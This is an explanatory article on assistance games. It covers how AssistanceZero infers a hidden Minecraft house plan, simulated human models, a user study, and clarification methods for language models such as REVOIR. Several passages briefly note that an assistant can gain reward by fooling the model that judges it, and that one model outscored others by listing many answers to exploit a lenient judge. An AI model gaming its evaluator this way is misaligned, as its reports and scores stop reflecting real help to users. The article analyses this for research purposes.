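Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. π(a) is the probability the policy head assigns to a. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a from this history, and N is the total for all actions. The constant c, set to 1 here, controls how much the search explores.

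The second part of the score is a bonus for actions that look promising but have had few trials. If π(a) is 0.3 and N is 16, an untried action gets a bonus of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If the action had already been tried three times, the bonus would be 0.3. A hundred simulations can't cover thousands of actions, so the search depends heavily on the policy head to narrow them down. The search also chooses each action in two steps, first the kind of action, such as placing or breaking, and then a location and block type if the action needs them.

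After the simulations, the assistant picks an action at random from those the search tried, favouring those it tried more often.

The search estimates rewards differently for the human's actions and the assistant's. Suppose the goal head gives a block a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the human then places that block. Because she can see the plan, her action is evidence that the block belongs there, and the goal head's estimate might rise to 95 per cent. The search therefore scores her actions using the prediction made after she acts. The assistant can't see the plan, so its actions provide no such evidence, and the search scores them using the prediction made beforehand. Using the earlier prediction also makes the estimates less noisy.

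### The value of placing one block

Consider a location at the top of a stone wall. The goal head gives a 60 per cent chance that the plan has a stone block there and a 40 per cent chance that it has air. The immediate expected reward for placing stone is

0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

If the chances are reversed, the expected reward is −0.2. Doing nothing earns 0, so an assistant that looked only one step ahead would place the block whenever the probability was above one half.

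Waiting can also have a higher value in the search than acting. Suppose the human is working on the next section of the wall, and her next action will show how high it should be. With the goal head's prediction at 60 per cent, about 60 of every 100 simulated human actions will continue the wall upwards and the other 40 will show that it's finished. After each one, the search runs the network again on the longer history, and the prediction moves close to 1 or 0. The simulated assistant then places the block in the 60 cases where it belongs and does nothing in the rest. Since the reward comes one step later, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, compared with 0.2 for placing the block at once and leaving it there.

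Waiting lets the human reveal more before the assistant decides, which is also why deference is worthwhile in the off-switch game. But in the building game, the assistant can also place the block now and break it if it turns out to be wrong. If the block has a 60 per cent chance of being right, this option is worth 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.58.

| Chance that the block belongs | Place it now and leave it | Wait one step, then decide | Place it now and break it if wrong |
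|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.20 | +0.57 | +0.58 |
| 40% | −0.20 | +0.38 | +0.37 |

In this example, waiting is barely better for the assistant than acting and repairing any mistake. Waiting would be far better if a wrong block could not be removed. The assistant also sees the human's next action whatever it does, so it can use the step to work on a block elsewhere that it is more sure about. An assistant trained on this game therefore has good reason to learn from the human but only a weak reason to wait for her to act. In the off-switch game, by contrast, acting is final and prevents the assistant from hearing from the human.

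The calculation also assumes that the network's predictions are consistent with each other. The updated belief, averaged over everything the human might do next, should equal the current one. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but no term in AssistanceZero's training enforces it. The goal head and the human-action head learn from the same games, so they should roughly agree if both learn well. If they don't, the search will overvalue or undervalue waiting.

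### What the network learns from

During training, the program that runs the games knows the plan and can use it to correct the network. It adjusts all four heads by reducing a single number, the loss, averaged over many recorded steps:

loss = KL(search ‖ policy) + 0.01 × (value − return)² − 3 × log P(θ) + w × KL(goal now ‖ goal then) − log P(h)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The five terms have the following effects:

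| Term | Weight | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | The policy head gives each action the same probability as the search did |
| Value | 0.01 | The value head predicts the discounted reward that actually followed |
| Goal | 3 | The goal head gives a high probability to the blocks in the actual plan |
| Goal stability | w, rising from 0 to 30 | The goal head stays close to the predictions it made when the game was played |
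| Human action | 1 | The human-action head gives a high probability to what the human actually did |

The policy and value terms come from AlphaZero, with slight changes. The other three are for the predictions that a hidden goal makes necessary.

The goal term gives the network a belief about the goal. It uses a logarithmic penalty, which is low for accurate probabilities and high for confident mistakes. If the network has seen many similar situations in which 60 per cent of the houses had stone at a certain location and the rest had air, the goal head's best prediction is a 0.6 probability of stone, which gives an average penalty of about 0.67. Predicting 0.9 raises the average to 0.98, because the penalty is much larger when the location turns out to be air.

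Bayes' rule would give the same answer for the houses and the human model that the training uses. The network can therefore learn to approximate a Bayesian belief without applying the rule, though what it learns is specific to that human model.

Laidlaw and colleagues found in practice that the goal head overfits to the houses it has seen most recently. The training schedule helps explain why. The program runs 256 games at once and pauses them after every 64 steps to train the network, so a game that lasts the full 1,500 steps stays in play for more than 20 rounds of training, and the network sees the same houses repeatedly. The stability term addresses this by penalising the goal head for moving away from the predictions it made when each step was first recorded.

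In each round of training, the assistant plays 64 steps in each of the 256 games, choosing its actions by search, while the simulated human builds according to the plan. The program adds these 16,384 steps to a store that holds the most recent 262,144. It then draws 65,536 steps from the store, adjusts the network to reduce the loss on them, and resumes the games with the updated network. After 500 rounds, the assistant has played about 8.2 million steps, equivalent to about 5,500 full-length games.

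This arrangement can avoid the problem that PPO ran into. Early on, the goal head's predictions are poor and few blocks look likely to be right, so the search rarely favours building. But the human keeps building, and the training program keeps comparing the goal head's predictions with the plan, so the network can learn about houses even while the assistant does nothing. Each recorded step supplies the right answer for all 1,100 locations, whereas PPO gets a single noisy reward. Once the goal head is more than 50 per cent sure of some blocks, the search can start placing them, and the policy head learns to do the same.

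Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that PPO has to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from the same noisy signal, while AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. Results from the PPO variant with a goal-prediction task suggest that better information about the plan isn't enough, since that network also learned from the correct plan but had no search to turn its predictions into actions.

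The comparison doesn't fully isolate why PPO did worse. PPO trained for 300 rounds of the same size, or about 4.9 million steps, without the extra computation that AssistanceZero uses for search. Longer training or an untested variant might narrow the gap. But PPO was given 21 attempts with different combinations of settings, so it is unlikely to have failed simply for lack of tuning.

### How much the assistant helped

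Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant for 1,000 games on houses it had not seen in training. Each assistant played with a simulated human that had learned to imitate how people build. For comparison, the simulated human also built alone. A helpful assistant should let the pair complete at least as much of the house as the human does alone, with fewer actions by the human.

| | House completed | Human's placing and breaking actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
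|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The margins of error are about 1 percentage point for the share completed, about 3 actions for the number of human actions, and at most 1.5 percentage points for the assistant's share. AssistanceZero's lead over PPO is therefore far too large to be due to chance.

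With AssistanceZero, the human took 42 fewer actions than when building alone, a drop of about a fifth, and the pair finished more of the house. The human took 2.0 actions for each percentage point completed, down from 2.8. The best PPO assistant reduced the human's actions by only nine. AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose its actions straight from the policy head, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation at test time.

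The human still built about 53 per cent of the house, roughly twice as much as the assistant. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even an ideal assistant would have to wait for evidence about parts of the plan it couldn't guess. The figures don't show how close AssistanceZero comes to that ideal, because nobody can compute the best response in a game of this size.

The test houses were new to the assistant, but the simulated human was the same one it had trained with. The results therefore show that it can infer new goals when the human behaves as in training. Whether it can do so with a real person depends on how closely the simulated human's behaviour matches that person's.

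## How was the human simulated, and did the assistant help real people?

Training AssistanceZero takes millions of steps of play with a human, far more than real people could supply, so a program takes the human's place. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight of these human models, compared them with recordings of real players, and trained an assistant with each one. They then tested one of the assistants with 16 people.

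### Eight simulated builders

Two of the models represent a person as a nearly perfect player. Laidlaw and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train them to build houses alone with the plan visible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model also received a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. This approximates Boltzmann rationality, a common assumption that people are more likely to choose better actions but still make mistakes. Neither model uses data from real people.

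Three other models imitate recorded play. Each is a network trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learns to predict a real player's next action from the plan and the current state of the game. The recordings cover just 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The person built alone in half of the games and had help from an experienced player in the other half. The helper did not see the plan or talk to the builder. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games, and one, called "combined", from all 18.

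The last three models add planning to each of the imitators, using a method called piKL. Jacob, Wu and colleagues developed piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) because imitators tend to play worse than the people they copy. For example, a chess imitator trained on about 10 million games by players rated around 1900 plays clearly below their level. Search programs such as AlphaZero play very well, but often in ways that people find hard to understand.

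For games like chess, piKL uses the same kind of tree search as AssistanceZero and scores actions by the same rule, but with the imitator's probability for each action in place of the policy head's. In effect, the search maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitator. The constant c in the scoring rule sets the size of the penalty, so a larger c keeps the final choice closer to the imitator's, even when another action would earn more reward.

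In chess, this raised the model's accuracy in predicting the moves of 1900-rated players from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These gains are small, but the models with search also played much better. With some values of c, they won more than 90 per cent of games against the imitation model without search and still predicted human moves more accurately than it did.

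### How well did the models match people?

Laidlaw and colleagues scored each model's predictions by cross entropy, the average of −log P(h), where P(h) is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 means a typical probability of about 15 per cent, which is good for a game with more than 20,000 possible actions. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone, to compare its speed with the recorded players' speed.

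| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with assistant | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
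| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models describe people poorly. Giving all 20,000 actions the same probability would score about 9.9, and the PPO model did worse than that because it often gave high probability to the wrong action. Both models also built nearly the whole house in five minutes, while people built less than half of it in that time.

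The imitators predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that their errors accumulate. A small mistake puts the imitator in a situation that no recorded player was in, which makes another mistake more likely. Planning helps here because the search can still work out which blocks the plan requires.

The combined piKL model built at close to human speed and predicted people almost as well as the best imitator. Its speed is partly a result of tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of c, and in five minutes the model completed 60 per cent of the house with c = 10, 44 per cent with c = 30 and 36 per cent with c = 50. They chose c = 30, but with that same setting the model also came within five percentage points of the human figures at three, ten and twenty minutes.

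Unlike in chess and Go, adding search made predictions slightly worse in Minecraft, especially when the person had help. The combined piKL model's cross entropy was 0.09 above the combined imitator's for people building alone and 0.21 above it for people with an assistant. One likely reason is that the piKL search plans as though the other player will do nothing. A builder that plans this way won't leave the roof to an assistant that is good at roofs, or place a block early to show what comes next. The model can pick up some of this behaviour from the assisted games, but only through its imitation component. The assistant therefore trained with a partner who hardly teaches, whereas much of the success in Malik and colleagues' cooking game came from the human's teaching.

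The imitators had only 18 games to learn from, so training varied the data by swapping block types throughout a scene, for example turning all the stone in both the plan and the world into wood. Training also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to make memorising harder. The best imitator's cross entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41 without the swaps and to 2.56 without dropout.

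Removing the imitator's memory of earlier steps raised the figure to 2.13. In the formal model, a person's action depends only on the current state and the goal, but real players were easier to predict from their history. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one network represent people of different skill levels, because a player's earlier moves indicate their skill.

### Which human model trains the best assistant?

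A human model that predicts people well is useful only if it leads to a good assistant. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models, then paired every assistant with every human model for 100 games. An assistant that has only learned the quirks of its training partner should do badly with the others. The table below gives the reported average number of blocks that the simulated human placed or broke for two of the human models, and the median over all eight.

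| Assistant's training partner | With the combined imitator | With the combined piKL model | Median over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 250 | 241 |
| PPO | 191 | 230 | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 192 | 215 | 212 |
| Imitation, solo games | 164 | 208 | 204 |
| Imitation, assisted games | 163 | 204 | 190 |
| Imitation, combined | 166 | 204 | 201 |
| piKL, solo games | 171 | 192 | 181 |
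| piKL, assisted games | 166 | 187 | 176 |
| piKL, combined | 159 | 183 | 182 |

Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models helped least, and those trained with piKL helped most. The median share of the house completed varied much less, from 84 to 89 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the simulated humans alone. With 100 games per pairing, the differences among the three piKL rows are too small to rank them. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the combined piKL model for their remaining experiments because that model also predicted people well and built at their speed.

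Three of the eight test partners were piKL models, which may have favored the piKL-trained assistants in the overall results. With the three imitators as partners, the assistant trained with the combined piKL model did as well as the one trained with the combined imitator: the simulated human took about 162 actions on average in both cases. With the three piKL models as partners, the simulated human averaged 182 actions with the piKL-trained assistant and 205 with the imitator-trained one. Training with piKL thus improved results with the more competent builders without worsening them with the slower ones.

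No assistant reduced the PPO model's workload, not even the one trained with it. The model took 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with an assistant. An assistant that works well with one kind of partner may not work well with another, and none of the eight models exactly matches real people.

The ranking of human models also rests entirely on simulated partners, because only one AssistanceZero assistant played with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question on people, using language models, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained one assistant with a language model instructed to play a user, and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. In writing tasks, 283 participants preferred the first assistant to the original model without this training 51 per cent of the time, which is no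 better than chance, and preferred the second to it 58 per cent of the time. When Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with the other's simulated user, the first assistant's scores fell sharply, while the second did well with both users. This cross-evaluation favoured the same assistant as the test with people, which makes Laidlaw and colleagues' ranking more credible, though helping someone write is very different from helping them place blocks.

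*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an earlier system that also used piKL for training partners. The system simulated players of varying skill and then trained a best response to them. Training also pulled the best response towards an imitator, to keep it from drifting away from human conventions. AssistanceZero's training has no such pull and relies on the human model alone to keep the assistant compatible with people.

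### Compared with assistants that learn by imitation

Most current AI assistants first learn to predict human-made text or code, then train on examples of good assistance (supervised fine-tuning). Laidlaw and colleagues built Minecraft versions of both stages to compare with AssistanceZero.

For the first stage, the combined imitator built houses in 10,000 games, and a network learned to predict the imitator's actions without seeing the plans. This network can assist by doing what it expects the human to do next, much as the programming tool GitHub Copilot completes a line of code. For the second stage, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of settings and kept the best.

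All the assistants then played with the combined piKL model as the human.

| | House completed | Human's placing and breaking actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained assistant | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 66 actions, or 27 per cent, leaving 179, while the other two saved four or five. The margin of error on the 179 is 11 actions, far smaller than the gap.

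The amount of practice may explain the gap, which is too large for tuning to be a likely cause. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy. AssistanceZero used the same recordings to build a human model, which it could then play with for as long as computing power allowed. This is an advantage wherever a good human model exists and examples of expert help are scarce. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because their developers can collect many more examples of good answers than nine Minecraft games provide.

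The comparison also leaves out RLHF, the method that assistance games are supposed to improve on. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons. First, RLHF usually assumes a single agent, but here a human acts in the same world as the assistant. Second, RLHF for language models usually has raters compare alternatives for a single reply, and the equivalent in Minecraft would be comparing alternatives for a single action. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether moving left was better than moving up. They add that, in language models, fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF.

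These are good reasons not to copy the usual procedure exactly, but raters could have compared longer stretches of play, such as a minute of building. An assistant trained on such ratings might have done much better than the fine-tuned one. The experiment therefore shows that AssistanceZero beats imitation learned from very few examples, but not whether it would beat RLHF.

### Sixteen people, five houses each

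In the human study, each of the 16 participants saw the plan of one house from the test set as a transparent blueprint in the game. Each participant built the house once alone for practice, then four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. The expert was an experienced player who was not an author of the paper. None of the assistants, including the expert, had seen the house before.

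People get faster at building a house they have built before, so a fixed order would have favored whichever condition came last. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore varied the order using a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. The study was also single-blind, so participants didn't know which assistant they had, or even whether the three assistants differed. To keep up with a live game, AssistanceZero ran only 20 simulations per action instead of the 100 it used in training.

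Participants rated each assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also placed and broke fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. To remove differences in skill, Laidlaw and colleagues divided each person's number of actions by the number that person needed alone. The reduction was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. This standard is fairly lenient because the test is only for an improvement, but with so few participants the effect had to be sizeable to meet it.

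Participants commented that the fine-tuned assistant was no help at all, which fits its 3 per cent contribution in simulation. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded when they removed a misplaced block, and this response matters for deference.

The comparison with the expert is more informative, because the expert also had to work out the plan by watching. AssistanceZero's rating is 0.9 points below the expert's on a five-point scale, about 60 per cent of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's rating to the expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues call AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place and report a "sizeable gap" in another, though the second description fits the ratings better.

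The study found that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human, which was based on 18 games by five people, was useful to real people. Woodward and colleagues had also tested a trained assistant on people, but their game had two possible goals, so the assistant could recover from a poor human model by guessing, which doesn't work with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

It is less certain how far this result extends beyond the study. Sixteen people are enough to detect a large average effect but too few to show whether the assistant fails badly with some kinds of player. The participants were also unusually easy to help. Each could see a complete plan and was trying to build exactly that, so their goal never changed and they could always tell a right block from a wrong one. By contrast, people who ask for help with writing an essay or planning a holiday often don't know what they want until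 they see a draft.

The stakes were also low. Participants received a $20 gift card however the house turned out, and removing a misplaced block took one action. Under those conditions, an assistant that builds on a 60 per cent guess is pleasant to work with. People would be much less happy with an assistant that sent emails or moved money on the same kind of guess, and the helpfulness ratings can't show whether AssistanceZero would become more cautious if its mistakes did more harm.

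Simulated users can also hide such problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and rarely pushed back when the assistant made an error, so assistants succeeded more often with them. Laidlaw and colleagues' human models at least learned from real builders, but all five builders were told to work quickly and efficiently, and none was confused about the task or changed their mind halfway through.

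Some later evidence from outside Minecraft suggests that inferring a person's goal helps real people. *MindZero* (2026) describes how to train a small language model to infer people's goals so that a separate helper program can act on them. Twelve participants each did four simulated household tasks. They finished 19.7 per cent faster with the trained model than alone, with a standard error of 6.3 points, but only 2.6 per cent faster when the helper used the same model without this training. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the same role, also without this training, they finished 23.4 per cent faster than alone. A capable general-purpose model may already infer everyday goals about as well as a small one trained to do so.

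## How have assistance games been carried over to language models?

Like the assistant in the building game, a chat assistant has to work out what its user wants, because users rarely put everything into their first message. At the end of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to turn a conversation into an assistance game and train a language model on it, but they don't try it themselves. Since then, several groups have implemented parts of this method, and one has implemented nearly all of it.

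### The recipe

In the proposed game, every message is an action, and the state is everything the user and the assistant have written so far. They take turns until the user ends the conversation. The goal, θ, is a description of a task, drawn from a large collection of things people might want done. One language model reads the description and writes the user's messages. The assistant sees only the conversation. At the end, another model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

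When a set of tests defines a programming assistant's goal, the tests replace the judge, and some of them can be hidden even from the simulated user.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect this game to have the usual advantages of assistance games over RLHF. The assistant can earn more reward by using a turn to ask a question, especially if the task is too complex to describe in a message or two. It gains nothing by persuading the simulated user that a failed task succeeded, because the judge compares the result with the task description. In the programming version, a bug that makes a hidden test fail lowers the reward even if the user never notices it, so the assistant has a reason to look for bugs without being asked.

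These incentives depend on the quality of the judge. An assistant that can't gain by fooling the user may still gain by fooling the model that scores it, and test cases reward only the behavior they cover. Suh and colleagues later trained an assistant in nearly this way. They used different models as judges in their final benchmark than in training, because an assistant can adapt to the biases of a particular judge.

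### Asking only when it pays

AssistanceZero's search doesn't transfer directly to conversation. AssistanceZero's goal head gives a probability for each block type at each location, but nobody can list everything a user might mean. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a handful of guesses written in plain language. Its system, REVOIR, needs no training. It wraps an existing language model in a program that decides at each turn whether to ask the user something or to act.

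The underlying model is an assistance game with a few additions for conversation. The assistant earns a reward at the end, which depends on the hidden goal, and pays a cost for the messages that it makes the user read and write. In one version, the assistant's answer ends the conversation. In the other, the user can accept the answer or send a correction. At each turn, REVOIR works as follows:

1. The language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants (five, in the question-answering tests).
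2. It scores how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, from 0 to 10. The program rescales the scores so that they add up to one, and the weighted list serves as the assistant's belief.
3. The model drafts an answer and scores the draft against each hypothesis. The weighted average of these scores is the expected reward for answering now.
4. The model proposes several questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each hypothesis, updates the belief, and drafts and scores a new answer. The weighted average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
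5. The program sends the best question if asking is worth more than acting. Otherwise it sends the answer.

If the user can make corrections, the value of acting also includes the assistant's expected reward after a correction, minus a penalty for that correction. REVOIR sets the probability of a correction to one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, so the probability is higher when that hypothesis is less certain.

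The scores in step 2 are a rough substitute for Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of the user's exact words under each hypothesis. A language model can compute this, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided doing so because the probabilities often depend on irrelevant features such as typos and text length.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The assistant assigns a 70 per cent probability to her meaning the 1947 film and 30 per cent to the 1994 remake, which had a different actor in the role. The user's payoff is 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one. A question and its reply together reduce that payoff by 0.1, and so does a correction.

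If the assistant's answer ends the conversation, naming the 1947 actor is worth 0.7. Asking which film the user means always leads to the right name but carries a penalty of 0.1, so it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the assistant should ask. If she can correct a wrong answer, the assistant should answer at once. It is right 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a second try with a penalty of 0.1, so answering is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Answering first is better in this case because the user has to make a correction only when the assistant is wrong, whereas she would always have to deal with a question.

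| Situation | Value of answering now | Value of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is final | 0.70 | 0.90 | Ask |
| The user can correct a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.90 | Answer |
| The user can correct it, but a wrong answer does harm worth 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Ask |

The last row applies to actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, where a correction comes too late to undo all the damage. REVOIR's definition of cost can include such harm, but in the question-answering tests cost depended only on message length, so those tests cover only the first two rows.

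The gain from asking has the same form as the value of deference in the off-switch game, but asking gives the user less control because the assistant still chooses what to do after the reply. REVOIR's assistant also cannot stop the user from correcting it, so its choice to answer first reflects an estimate that mistakes will be easy to fix, not an attempt to avoid oversight.

REVOIR calculates the value of the answer to a question, which many earlier systems don't. A common approach is to ask the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, and to stop once the uncertainty is low enough. Such a system might ask whether the user needs the actor's name for a quiz or an essay. The reply would reveal more about her intentions, but the name would be the same, so REVOIR would give the question no value and still apply a penalty for asking it.

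### What REVOIR gained

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested the system on CondAmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible meanings. One language model played the user, who had one of the meanings in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. "ReAct" is a common prompting method that has the model reason before each action and leaves the decision to ask entirely to the model. "Contacts" are the assistant's questions plus the user's corrections, per conversation. The two systems that account for costs had the same number of free words per message.

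| Method | Answer is final: questions | Score | User can correct: contacts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Reduce uncertainty, counting costs | 8.2 | 0.53 | 9.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| ReAct, shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

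REVOIR's clearest advantage here is that it asks less of the user. Once corrections were possible, it cut its questions from 5.2 to 2.4 and relied on 1.2 corrections, which fits the calculation above. The other methods that could ask questions all needed more contacts with the user than before. REVOIR's scores were only slightly better than ReAct's, and it used about eight times as much text (20,900 tokens per conversation against 2,600, where a token is a word or part of one). With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR answered more accurately than every ReAct variant.

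REVOIR's gains held up when the simulated user became inattentive and sometimes gave replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't cover. But the simulated user was an imperfect stand-in for a person even when attentive. Human annotators read 89 conversations and agreed with the simulated user on 72 of them about whether the final answer was satisfactory. The simulated user had accepted seven of the 15 answers that the annotators rejected. A test with such a user may therefore miss many of the corrections that real people would make.

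The judge also didn't penalise long answers, so a system could score well by covering every meaning of a question. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, it did this by listing many possible answers, and it outscored every system that asked questions. Asked about Santa, for example, it named the actors from five versions of the story. This test involved no training, but training against such a judge would reward the same habit.

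The second test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which the assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences satisfied. REVOIR, using Llama-3.1-70B with examples of users' preferences in its prompt, satisfied 56.0 per cent for new users and 58.8 per cent for users who were among the examples. The best fine-tuned assistant, which had learned when to ask by imitating a version of itself that knew the preferences, satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR.

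Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 per cent for the new users and 51.5 per cent for the others, so the examples account for roughly half of its lead over the fine-tuned assistant. REVOIR also applied the benchmark's scoring rule to its guesses about the user, which helped it judge which questions mattered. But it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other assistants could ask at any time.

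REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it undervalues a question whose main use is to set up a better one. It has also been tested only with simulated users. More importantly for the argument about deference, people wrote the program that decides whether to ask. REVOIR shows that the reasoning behind assistance games works in conversation when a system carries it out explicitly, but not that a network would learn to reason this way.

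### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer clarifying questions when they reasoned for longer. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked for very few clarifications. Its accuracy improved only slightly and inconsistently, and stayed below REVOIR's. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. They suggest that the models use the additional reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they have understood the question.

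Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking the user questions when it could expect corrections, which is sensible if corrections take little effort. But GPT-5.4-mini also asked little when its answer was final and a wrong guess lost the whole reward. All these models are small and inexpensive, so the largest ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that stronger reasoning alone doesn't make an assistant consult the user when it should.

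### Training a model to weigh the cost of asking

REVOIR works out the value of a question anew each time. A trained model could instead learn to recognise when a question is worth its cost. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to do this. In each practice conversation, another copy of the model played a user with an ambiguous question, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won (the men's team or the women's?). The assistant could guess, ask one clarifying question, or give an answer for each meaning. Its reward was

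accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The prompt told the assistant the values of α and β, which varied between conversations. If a question would raise the expected accuracy from 60 to 75, for example, the assistant should ask when α is 2 but not when it is 20.

Berant and colleagues trained the assistant with a method called reinforced self-training. They generated many conversations, selected the best ones, trained the assistant to imitate them, and repeated the process three times. But a lucky guess can earn a higher reward than a careful question, so selecting the highest-scoring conversations would teach the assistant to guess. They therefore averaged the reward of each strategy, such as "ask, then answer", over all possible meanings of the user's question, and trained the assistant to imitate only conversations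 that followed the best strategy. This average serves as the expected reward under the assistant's belief, with every meaning equally likely.

The trained assistant earned an average reward of 6.6 on ambiguous general-knowledge questions. The same model without this training earned −20.1, even with instructions to reason about the costs, and 1.3 if it always answered directly. On questions about financial documents, the trained model earned 54.3, against 33.0 for the untrained model with reasoning and 45.5 for one that always asked. It also responded correctly to changes in the cost of asking, which general-purpose models didn't always do. This is how often each model asked about the general-knowledge questions:

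| Cost of a question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked fewer, but it lost points by giving long answers that covered several meanings. Both Gemini models could give more of the correct answers than Gemma could. At penalties not used in training, the trained model asked at rates between those for the nearest penalties that were used, so it had learned more than a separate rate for each penalty.

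This training approximately solves a very small assistance game. The assistant learns a good response to one simulated user, the reward depends on a hidden goal, and asking a question raises the reward only if it improves the result by more than the penalty for asking. But the assistant can ask at most once, and it doesn't have to find out how much the user minds being asked.

### Learning what to ask

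Many requests leave out more than one detail. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to ask users questions about the picture they wanted. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user was given the full description and told to reveal only what the assistant asked for. The assistant then wrote a new description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the missing details that this description contained.

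Training used a version of GRPO, a common method for language models. It ran each task 32 times and compared each run's reward with the group's average, then made the choices in the better runs more likely and those in the worse runs less likely. A detail that every run guesses correctly doesn't affect the comparison, so the assistant learns mainly from questions that uncovered something other runs missed. Because the reward comes at the end of a run, the method can also credit an early question for making a later one possible, which REVOIR's one-step calculation can't do.

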